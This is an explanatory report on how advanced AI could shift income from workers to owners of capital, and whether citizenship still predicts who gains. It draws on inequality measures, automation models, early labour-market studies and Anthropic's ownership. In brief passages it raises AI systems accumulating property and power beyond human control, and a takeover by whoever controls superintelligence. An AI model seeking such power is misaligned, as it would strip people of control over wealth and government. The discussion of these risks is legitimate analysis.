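# Who Would Gain and Lose Most from Advanced AI, and Whether Citizenship Predicts It

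## The question and how to measure it

Advanced AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most or all economically valuable work as well as people can. It could raise the world's output enormously but also remove employers' reason to pay most people a wage. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers therefore ask who would end up with the wealth and power, and whether that would depend on nationality. If American companies came out ahead, a cleaner in Ohio might become well off along with the rest of the country. But the cleaner might instead fare much like cleaners in other countries, and a shareholder in Ohio much like one in Seoul.

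People who talk about an AI race between countries usually assume that a nation's people gain or lose together. On this national view, the leading country collects the profits and taxes, and its people benefit through wages, public services and protection from attack. On the positional view, a person's fate depends on owning capital, controlling computing power, or being someone the rulers still need, and citizenship alone provides none of these. Which view is right depends on whether the gains would reach people through national channels, such as local wages and public spending, or through assets and positions that most citizens lack.

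In *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015), the economist Branko Milanovic pictures the world's incomes as a flagpole, with the poorest people at the bottom and the richest at the top. Each country is a plaque covering the stretch between its poorest and richest people. A person can climb the plaque, migrate to a higher one, or hope that the plaque itself rises, "carrying, as it were, the entire population with it". People who hold the national view expect AI to move whole plaques up or down, while those who hold the positional view expect it to stretch them, so that the top of a plaque can rise sharply even if the bottom stays put or slips.

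Writers on advanced AI tend to keep both possibilities open. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI could bring enough abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. They also warn of a "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far smarter than people). They advise keeping access to the strongest AI open to many parties, both within and across countries, which makes sense only if either division could matter.

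In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks using a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers and governments. For two of the risks, "inequality and unemployment" and "power centralization", they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10%, even with practical safeguards in place. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, which is a low threshold for anything that affects the whole world economy. The ranking fits the positional view, but it isn't evidence against the national view because its categories were roles and industries.

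### Terms and groups

Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as factories, data centres, robots and software, as well as shares and other financial claims on them. The labour share is the part of total income that people receive for working, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. Full automation means that AI and robots can do all work. The labour share could fall well before then if employers can buy a machine's work for less than a person's. Compute is the computing power, mainly AI chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it.

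Definitions of AGI differ in ways that matter for wages. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean an AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such a system could take over the work of accountants and programmers while plumbers and nurses kept earning wages, so a forecast of AGI in this sense is not a forecast of full automation.

Most people in the world are non-owners, meaning they have little or no capital and live on wages or public payments. Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026), in *Capitalization of the world*, find that the share of the world's people who receive more than $100 a year from interest, dividends, rents and private pensions rose from 12% in 2000 to 27% in 2020. Nearly three in four people were still below that very low threshold in 2020. The Gini coefficient of this income, which runs from 0 when everyone receives the same to 100% when one person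 receives everything, fell only from 97% to 94%.

The groups this report compares overlap. A nurse who owns a flat and has a pension fund is a wage worker, a homeowner and a shareholder, and AI could help some of those interests while hurting others. "Leading countries" are those whose companies build frontier models.

| Group | What it mainly relies on today | What ties it to a country |
|---|---|---|
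| Wage workers | Pay for work | Local wage levels and the right to work there |
| Home owners | A home and the rise in its price | The home cannot move |
| Shareholders, including pension savers | Dividends and share prices | Tax law, but people can own foreign shares |
| Founders and staff of AI companies | Stakes in the company, and influence over its models | The law of the company's home state |
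| Officials and soldiers | State pay, and the state's need for their service | The state that employs them |
| Citizens of leading countries | Wages, a vote where elections are free, a claim on public money | Citizenship itself |
| Migrants in leading countries | Wages | Residence, often without a vote or a full claim on public money |
| People elsewhere | Wages, farming and small trade | A state with fewer AI companies to tax |

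### Three outcomes that can come apart

A person can be better off in absolute income (what they can buy), in their share of total wealth, or in power. One of these can rise while another falls.

Recent history shows that people's incomes can rise while their rank in the world falls. *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (Milanovic 2024) describes how, over thirty years, hundreds of millions of people in Asia overtook others in the West in the world income ranking. Many of those they passed had rising real incomes at the time. Over the same period, relative inequality in the world fell, but the average dollar gap between two randomly chosen people grew.

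A group's wealth can grow quickly while its share of the total stays small. According to the World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* (2026), the wealth of the poorest half of adults has grown by about 3.4% a year over three decades, slightly faster than that of the richest tenth. Yet the poorest half still own only 2% of all wealth, while the richest tenth own three-quarters. Billionaires' wealth grew by about 8% a year. Income is less concentrated than wealth, with the poorest half receiving 8% and the richest tenth 53%.

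The same figures show roughly how exposed non-owners are. An adult in the poorest half by income receives about $5,100 a year, and an adult in the poorest half by wealth owns about $6,500. The two halves overlap heavily, though not completely. If that income stopped, selling everything they own would replace it for about fifteen months.

Power is the ability to change what governments and companies do, whether by voting, striking, commanding troops or deciding who may use a data centre. There is no standard index of power. A rise in income is weak evidence about it, because a person could receive a generous public income and have no means of defending it.

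### How much country predicts now

The best-known baseline for income comes from Milanovic's 2015 paper. He took household surveys from around 2008, covering 118 countries and 94% of the world's population, and divided each country's people into 100 groups from poorest to richest. That gave more than 11,000 groups, each with an average income in international dollars, which correct for differences in local prices. He then tested how well a regression could predict the logarithm of each group's income using only its country's GDP per person and Gini coefficient.

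Those two facts accounted for 66% of the variation when every country counted equally, and 61% when countries were weighted by population. When average years of schooling replaced GDP, the figures were 48% and 53%. When country was the only predictor, they were 73% and 66%. Effort, luck, parents, sex and race can account only for the rest. Milanovic regards his figures as a lower bound on the role of circumstances people cannot control.

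He also compared people of the same rank in different countries, for example the poorest twentieth of each population. Within any one rank, the two country facts explain about 90% of the variation, partly because fixing the rank removes most of the class differences. For the poorest twentieth, each extra Gini point in their country goes with an income almost 6% lower, and the country would have to be about 7.5% richer to make up for it. This loss shrinks at higher ranks, reaches zero around the sixteenth of the twenty, and becomes a gain above that. Inequality makes little difference to people in the middle ranks, who receive a similar share of income almost everywhere, so their incomes depend almost entirely on how rich their country is.

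That is good evidence that the national view held in 2008. It applies to a world with advanced AI only if the middle keeps receiving its usual share, which most people in the middle earn by working.

The citizenship premium is the extra income a person has because of the country they belong to, compared with a similar person elsewhere. Milanovic measured it by country of residence, which is nearly the same as citizenship in practice because fewer than 3% of people live outside the country of their birth. He puts the premium relative to the Democratic Republic of Congo, the poorest country in his data, at 355% for the United States, 329% for Sweden, 164% for Brazil and 32% for Yemen. The order is plausible, but the sizes cannot be right. His regression implies a typical Congolese income of about $185 a year. Adding 355% gives roughly $840, a third of what the same paper reports for the poorest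 hundredth of Americans. The percentages seem to come from treating coefficients on the logarithm of income as plain income ratios, then subtracting one. Converting the American coefficient properly gives an income about 95 times the Congolese one.

The gap was still wide in 2018. For that year, Milanovic compared the "core" (Western Europe, North America, Oceania and Japan) with a "periphery" of all other countries except China. The core's median income was about eight times the periphery's after adjusting for prices, and more than 22 times at market exchange rates. Only 1.4% of people in the core had incomes below the periphery's median, and only 2.9% of people in the periphery had incomes above the core's. The bloc a person lived in was therefore a fairly good guide to which half of the combined income ranking they were in.

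### The Theil index

To say how much of the world's inequality lies between countries, economists need a measure that splits cleanly into parts. The Gini coefficient does not, because the incomes of different countries overlap and leave a remainder that belongs to neither part. The Theil index, named after the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil, does. Its usual form, Theil T, is

T = (1/N) × Σ (x/μ) × ln(x/μ)

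Here N is the number of people, x is each person's income, μ is the average income and ln is the natural logarithm. T is zero when everyone has the same income, and it rises to ln N when one person has everything. For a world made up of countries it separates into

T = Σ s × ln(s/p) + Σ s × T(country)

where s is a country's share of world income, p is its share of world population, and T(country) is the index worked out inside that country alone. The left-hand sum is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their country's average. The right-hand sum is inequality within countries. "Country explains 40% of inequality" means that the left-hand sum is 40% of T.

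Theil L, or the mean log deviation, is a closely related measure that averages ln(μ/x). *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) explains that T weights each country's internal inequality by its share of income, while L weights it by its share of population. T is also more sensitive to changes among the rich, and L to changes among the poor. Most of Milanovic's estimates use L, partly because its within-country part would stay the same if all gaps between countries disappeared. A drawback of L for studying full automation is that it becomes infinite if anyone's income is zero.

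Every recent estimate shows the between-country part shrinking, though they differ on its size. In the 2015 paper, it fell from 81% of world inequality in 1988 to 70% in 2008. Milanovic's later figures start from the same 81% and reach 55% in 2018. The World Inequality Report's *Global inequality from 1820 to now* (2021), based on work by Chancel and Piketty, gives lower figures of about 10% in 1820, more than 55% in 1980 and around 30% in 2020. In *The present and future of global inequality* (2026), Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman measure spending instead of income. They put the between-country part at about 70% in 2000 and expect it to drop below half by the mid-2030s.

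Much of the spread comes from what the researchers count. Milanovic uses household surveys of after-tax income, while Chancel and Piketty divide up all national income before most taxes and transfers. Rich people tend to understate their incomes in surveys, which makes inequality within countries look smaller than it is and the role of country look larger. Researchers disagree about the size of this error. Pinkovskiy, Sala-i-Martin and colleagues, in *Inequality within countries is falling*, correct the surveys for it and find that inequality within countries has been declining for most of a decade or longer, whereas tax data suggest a rise.

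The cause of the long decline is less disputed. Poor, populous countries, above all China and then India, grew faster than rich ones. This effect is weakening. China is now rich enough that, by Milanovic's estimate, its growth has had almost no effect on between-country inequality since about 2018, and further convergence depends on India and the large African countries. In VoxEU's *Income inequality and citizenship*, he expected the "citizenship rent" to shrink but to outlast even a century of much faster growth in poor countries. He thought class might eventually matter more than location again, as it did in the mid-nineteenth century.

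Country already predicts wealth less well than it predicts income. Measured by the Gini coefficient, gaps between countries make up about two-thirds of world income inequality but only around half of wealth inequality. The average adult in North America and Oceania owns more than sixteen times as much as the average adult in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Inequality Report. Within North America and Oceania, the average adult in the richest tenth owns more than 520 times as much as the average adult in the poorest half. These ratios are not strictly comparable, because a gap between two regional averages will look smaller than a gap between top and bottom. Still, if income came to depend on ownership alone, its distribution would start to look like that of wealth.

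### Two countries, with and without wages

To see what that shift would do, suppose countries A and B have 100 people each, and 10 people in each country own all of its capital. A produces 10,000 a year and B produces 2,000. In the first case, the labour share is 60%, everyone in a country earns the same wage, and the owners receive the rest on top of their wages. In the second, the labour share falls to zero and output stays the same. In the third, there are still no wages, but each country taxes its output at 20% and divides the money equally among its own citizens.

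| | Non-owner in A | Non-owner in B | Owner in A | Owner in B | Inequality between countries (T) | Inequality within countries (T) | Part that country explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share 60% | 60 | 12 | 460 | 92 | 0.243 | 0.426 | 36% |
| Labour share zero | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.243 | 2.303 | 10% |
| Labour share zero, 20% tax paid out | 20 | 4 | 820 | 164 | 0.243 | 1.436 | 14% |

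The between-country figure is the same in every row, and only the inequality within countries changes. A and B each have half of the people, but A has five-sixths of the income and B has one-sixth, so that figure is 5/6 × ln(5/3) + 1/6 × ln(1/3), or 0.243. When wages vanish, a tenth of the people in each country receive everything, the index within each country rises to ln 10, and the share of inequality that country explains falls to about a tenth. Theil L gives higher percentages, 49% with wages and 19% with the tax, but it can't be calculated for the row in which 180 people have nothing.

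The example also shows that people's incomes can rise while their share of national income falls. With the tax, non-owners in A receive 18% of their country's income, down from 54% when they had wages. If automation tripled output, that smaller share would buy exactly what their wages used to buy. If output grew tenfold, they would each have 200, more than three times their old pay. But they would have no work to withhold if the owners wanted the tax repealed.

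Citizenship can still matter even though the percentage has fallen. It matters less for owners, since an owner in B with 200 is far better off than a non-owner in A. For non-owners, its importance depends entirely on the payments. With wages, a non-owner in A gets five times as much as one in B, and country accounts for all the inequality among non-owners. Without wages or payments, non-owners in both countries get nothing. National payments restore the five-to-one ratio, so country again accounts for all the inequality among them. If the two countries pooled the same tax and divided it equally, each of the 200 people would receive 12, and citizenship would make no difference to what non-owners get.

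Some people who earn wages may also not receive public payments. A migrant from B who works in A earns 60 regardless of citizenship. Once the only income is a payment from each country to its citizens, the same migrant gets 4 from B, or nothing if B pays only citizens who live there.

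## How automation moves income from workers to owners

In the two-country example, wages disappeared by assumption. They would actually disappear only if machines could replace people almost everywhere in the economy. Most machines have so far needed people to run them, so workers have gained when owners bought more machines.

### Why capital has raised wages so far

Suppose a haulage company has ten drivers and eight lorries. A ninth and a tenth lorry would each put another driver to work, but an eleventh would stand idle unless the company offered better pay to hire a driver away from a competitor. As haulage companies buy more lorries, each lorry earns its owner less and drivers can ask for higher pay.

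The marginal product of capital is the extra output from one more unit of capital, and it roughly sets what owners can earn per unit. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker, and competition between employers pushes wages towards it. As capital accumulates, its marginal product falls while labour's rises.

Whether owners or workers gain more depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace people with equipment. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and companies respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is 2. As capital accumulates, owners' share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

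### Shares and wages in a worked example

Economists often study this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r), where s = 1/(1−r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital, and s is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If workers and owners receive their marginal products, the capital share of income is aK^r / (aK^r + (1−a)L^r), where r = (s−1)/s.

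If a is 0.4, one worker with one unit of capital produces an output of 1. The wage is 0.60 and the capital share is 40%, whatever the elasticity. If capital per worker then rises to 100 with no change in technology, output depends on the elasticity, s. When s is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.4/100 + 0.6), or 1.66. When s is 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)², or 21.16.

| Elasticity (s) | Output | Capital share | Return on each unit of capital | Wage | Wage compared with the start |
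|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, any s | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.7% | 0.0001 | 1.64 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 6.31 | 40% | 0.025 | 3.79 | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21.16 | 87% | 0.18 | 2.76 | 4.6 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 40.6 | 98.5% | 0.40 | 0.60 | No change |

If the elasticity is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in capital cuts owners' total income from it by 97%. If the elasticity is 2, the same increase leaves owners with 87% of all income but also raises the wage to 4.6 times what it was, so pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls.

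Under perfect substitution, by contrast, a machine does exactly what a person does, so extra machines don't make the person's time more valuable. No employer will pay someone more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. The wage stays at 0.60 while output grows about fortyfold, and owners receive all of the growth.

Pay could even fall if people and machines competed for something scarce. If land and energy always took 5% of income, and machines and people were otherwise perfect substitutes, the same hundredfold increase in capital would cut the wage by about 17% while output rose 34-fold.

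### Piketty's spiral, past and future

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns. He held that only heavy redistribution, or shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs, interrupt the process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a response published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

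Piketty's account holds only if the elasticity is above 1. Otherwise, accumulation by the rich lowers the return on capital, raises wages and corrects itself. Trammell and Patel compare the rich to owners of oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new well earns more, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

Evidence suggests that the elasticity has been below 1. The capital share in rich countries has long stayed between about 20% and 40%, which would be a coincidence if capital easily replaced labour. It has risen recently, to as much as 44% in American business outside farming. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least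 in the United States.

Most innovations save labour, which also suggests that companies are short of labour. If an economy instead had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on getting more out of capital. Growth in the most advanced economies has also been roughly steady, whereas an economy that could expand through capital alone should speed up with each improvement in technology.

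Piketty's main evidence to the contrary comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was low relative to output and its share of income also dipped. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily then. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that the stock of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and prices. Their case about the past is strong, but it is based on machines that needed people to operate them.

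Advanced AI and robots could run, repair and build other machines, so Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 and the owners' share of income to approach 100%. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could make every good or service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work in such a world, and even earn very high wages, but production would no longer depend on them.

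They estimate that if every American's wealth consisted of shares in the same index fund, the shift from wages to capital income would raise the US income Gini from 0.42 to about 0.75. They expect it to go higher because share ownership is much more concentrated than wealth as a whole. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the Gini could settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

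Wealth inequality would keep rising if people saved at different rates. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 80% of its income from capital while the other reinvests 60%. If capital earns 5% a year, the first family will be 1.6 times as rich as the second after fifty years. If capital earns 50%, which is conceivable when factories can build factories, it will be about 41 times as rich. Both families would be far richer than at the start, but a family with no capital would still have nothing, because it would have no wage to save from.

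Rich people also tend to earn higher returns. They can spread the fixed cost of good advice over a larger fortune and invest in private companies that are closed to most savers. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel concede that AI might narrow the gap in returns by helping small savers pool their money, but they doubt the gap would close. Wealth also depends on appetite for risk. Among people with the same saving rate and opportunities, those who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, would eventually own almost everything.

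New fortunes have often displaced old ones because founders and early employees kept part of the companies they built. People would lose this way of building wealth if the entrepreneurs were themselves software that somebody owns. This spiral does not depend on nationality, since an owner in Seoul and an owner in Ohio with the same savings and returns would pull ahead of their neighbours at the same rate. A person's country still matters because of taxes and because Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones.

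### Would the labour share fall all the way?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but calls a labour share of zero a "knife-edge". Albrecht sees two ways the labour share could fall to zero. In one, machines are perfect substitutes for people, so human work has no advantage in any task. In the other, people still earn something, but capital grows without limit and its income becomes far larger than their pay. For capital to keep growing, its return must stay above depreciation plus the compensation savers demand for waiting, no matter how much capital there is.

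The CES example shows how much this condition matters. With an elasticity of 2, the return on a unit of capital falls from 0.40 towards a floor of 0.16. We can treat these figures as yearly rates and suppose that savers want a return of 4% a year after depreciation.

| Yearly depreciation | Return needed | Where capital per worker stops | Final capital share | Final wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | It never stops | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit |
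| 20% | 24% | 9 | 67% | 1.08 |
| 30% | 34% | 1.8 | 47% | 0.68 |

The highest rate in the table is realistic for some equipment. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year. Albrecht argues that rapid progress makes AI a good substitute for labour but also makes last year's AI obsolete, so the two effects counteract each other.

That doesn't settle the dispute in Albrecht's favour, because equipment becomes obsolete quickly when its replacement is better or cheaper, and a saver's money then buys more capacity than before. Albrecht also accepts that robots building robots would make capital cheaper to replace and weaken diminishing returns. Whether the labour share stops falling at a half, at a tenth or not at all therefore depends on magnitudes that economists can't yet estimate for advanced AI. A high capital share also doesn't necessarily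 mean that workers are worse off. In the table, they do best in the row where that share approaches 100%, because capital is still raising the value of their time.

Albrecht also objects that workers could end up paying for a tax on capital, which is Trammell and Patel's main remedy. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, they will invest less until the return before tax rises enough to provide it. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. In the row with 20% depreciation, a 20% tax on owners' income after depreciation would raise the return savers need before tax to 5%. Capital per worker would settle at 7.1 instead of 9, and the wage would fall from 1.08 to 1.00. The tax would raise 0.07 per worker, so workers would be slightly worse off even if the government gave them all of it.

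This result depends on savers refusing to accept less than 4%. If they would take less, more of the tax would fall on owners. The result also assumes that people still earn wages. If full automation has eliminated wages, a tax can't reduce pay, although it can slow growth and may drive capital abroad. Albrecht's warning therefore applies most strongly during a transition, when machines are spreading but employers still need many people.

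### Work that people want from people

Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human musician, teacher or nurse even if a machine performs equally well. The economist Alex Imas is among those who stress this kind of demand. If output grew tenfold and people spent a fifth of their income on work they wanted a person to do, total pay for it would be 2.0 in the units of the CES example, more than three times the original 0.60.

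Trammell and Patel reply that full automation in their sense can coexist with human performers. Workers' share of income then depends on whether people move their spending towards human work as machine-made alternatives become plentiful. That share will shrink if people treat a machine's concert as a fairly good substitute for a human one, but workers could keep a substantial part of income, perhaps indefinitely, if people regard the two as different things altogether. Evidence about what people buy today is only a partial guide, since few have had to choose between a person and an equally good machine.

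Owners of capital would be the main customers for this work because they would have most of the money. Much of the work would have to be done in person, so a carer or dance teacher living near wealthy owners could do well while an equally skilled one in a poor country found few customers. Location would therefore matter a great deal, though a migrant could benefit from it as much as a citizen.

A related argument is that value moves to whatever remains scarce. If AI makes legal research almost free but a client still needs a person to appear in court, spending may shift from the research to the appearance. Trammell and Patel accept that if labour remained a bottleneck for some important goods, demand for it would soar and its share of income could rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Trammell also thinks a steady flow of new goods might slow growth driven by capital alone, but is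 unlikely to do so permanently.

However, scarcity protects wages only if people provide what is scarce, and the next bottleneck could be energy, land or chips. The gains would then go to whoever owned those. People may go on preferring human work in restaurants and sport, and those jobs could still support the people who do them, but Patel doubts that they would slow down an economy that was building solar collectors around a star.

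### The assumption that owners keep what they own

The critics so far argue within Trammell and Patel's model. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi agrees that the model's conclusion follows from its premises but thinks the premises are implausible. They include that property rights are secure on an unlimited scale, and that people still own most of the capital and can control what very capable AI does with it. Zvi argues that if AI systems could own property, they would earn the best returns and end up with nearly everything.

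Ownership depends on someone enforcing it. Zvi expects that voters would redistribute extreme fortunes if they still controlled the state. If some other group or the AI systems were in control, shares would be worth only what they chose to honour. This dependence weakens the forecast that today's richest families would inherit the future, but it doesn't make non-owners any safer. It also complicates the positional view, because owning capital would protect a person only if they, or someone on their side, also had power.

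Zvi disagrees with Trammell and Patel about whether inequality would matter in itself. Someone with a long life and a thousand times today's income might not mind that others own galaxies. Zvi worries more that great wealth turns into political power. Non-owners would depend on redistribution or charity to survive, but in a world that rich, a very small tax could support them in comfort if a government could still collect it.

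### The first evidence from the labour market

Today's economies are far from full automation, but they offer some evidence about whose work AI replaces. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by how far large language models could take over their tasks.

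Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths. Across all ages, employment rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth.

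The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Layoffs can't explain it, because departures also fell, and among young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. The researchers also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where it mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps them. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second. This fits the theory that a machine can lower demand for workers by substituting for their work or raise it by complementing their work.

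Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller effect than ADP's records do. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. That difference shrinks to 9 points after accounting for how many graduates work in each occupation, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, after also controlling for interest rates and home working. Education may be a rival explanation, but it may also be how AI affects employment, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies, so the end of that industry's hiring boom can't explain all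 of it.

In the US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The ADP records, however, show little change in base pay. Both can be true if employers still pay the same for a given job but more graduates have to take lower-paying jobs.

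In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). These jobs had declined by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. Most of the missing workers were people employers never hired. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may also have contributed.

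Estimates of missing jobs depend heavily on the trend chosen. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the 2015–19 growth rate and found a shortfall twice as large. Levanon is Burning Glass's chief economist, so even closely connected researchers can reach very different totals. The existence of a shortfall is easier to trust than its size. *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the main white-collar sectors kept increasing their output while their employment fell 1.9% from its November 2022 peak. Automation would produce more output from fewer workers, but these figures don't show whether owners, customers or the remaining staff received the gains.

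*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, also finds a change in hiring in France. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Contract terminations have fallen too, and total employment at firms that report heavy use of AI doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. That is a serious loss for people starting out, though it hardly shows in total employment.

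In Canada, by contrast, employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI, according to Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). In November 2026 the agency again reported no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure too. *The Weakest Link*, a Canadian study of the youth labour market, ties part of the decline to shops and restaurants, where many young people work and vacancies have fallen especially fast. Still, the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find a job, so AI may be affecting some Canadians without yet changing the overall figures.

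### Age and occupation against country

None of these studies analyses workers from several countries together, so age, occupation and country can only be compared roughly. Within the United States, employment trends differ sharply by age and occupation. In exposed occupations, employment has grown in the age group that includes 45-year-olds but shrunk in the one that includes 23-year-olds, so citizenship of the leading AI country has not protected younger workers.

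Young people in other rich countries face something similar. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo finds that AI has affected the labour market mainly through hiring and entry, as in the American and French data. The Stanford research institute SIEPR also describes studies that found AI reduced hiring of young, exposed workers in Britain. A first-time job seeker in Paris may therefore have more in common with one in Chicago than either has with an experienced worker at home. However, national conditions can hide or outweigh the pattern, as Canada shows, and none of the studies covers a poor country.

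So far, age and occupation seem to predict who has lost work to AI better than country does, at least among rich countries. Country still predicts far more about how well off a person is after the loss. The 13% loss of earnings among the most exposed American graduates is small compared with the eightfold gap in median income that Milanovic found between the rich core and the periphery in 2018. A young programmer in Ohio can lose a great deal to AI and remain much better off than most of the world, as long as they can find another job at American wages.

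## Who owns the AI companies, chips and data centres

When AI moves income from workers to owners, the money goes first to companies. Many of those companies belong partly to other companies, investment funds and foundations, so tracing the profits to people takes several steps. Some of the profits of a company headquartered in California can go to people in Oslo or Doha.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

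About 44% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who buy its model, Claude, through an Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account, and the cloud company keeps a fee on those sales. Anthropic also rents computing power from these companies. It has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 (about $16.5 billion a year) and Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years (about $11 billion a year), however much capacity it uses, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has a contract worth another $1.25 billion a month with SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (Axios, 2026).

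Data centre owners in turn buy chips and electricity. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures many of them, and Micron makes memory. An announcement published by GIC, Singapore's state investment fund, lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five more from Google and Broadcom. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so electricity companies also receive part of what customers pay for AI.

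Some suppliers earn money from Anthropic in several ways. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, total roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Unless Anthropic defaults, its suppliers will collect their money even if its shareholders never receive a dividend.

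Most of the big chip and cloud companies trade on stock markets, so their owners include savers all over the world, and a company's nationality is a poor guide to who receives its profits. Investors outside Taiwan hold roughly three-quarters of TSMC, while the Taiwanese government's development fund holds about 6%. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang owns less than 4% of the company. Power stations have more varied owners, including shareholders, cities and national governments. Trammell and Patel point out that American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states, so those states could earn money from AI's demand for energy as well as from shares.

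### Profits and votes at the AI developers

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale.

Anthropic now has about 13.4 billion shares, judging by the holdings and percentages in its prospectus plus the extra shares sold at closing. If the company paid out all its profits, each dollar would be divided roughly as follows.

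| Owner | Cents of each dollar |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.5 |
| Google | 13 |
| The seven co-founders together | 12.5 |
| Buyers in the public offering | 8.5 |
| The other six companies in the private sale (new shares only) | 1.5 |
| Staff, venture capital funds, state funds and others | 50 |

Staff options and convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) could raise the total to about 18 billion shares and change these proportions. Amazon's notes alone could lift its stake to 23.6%.

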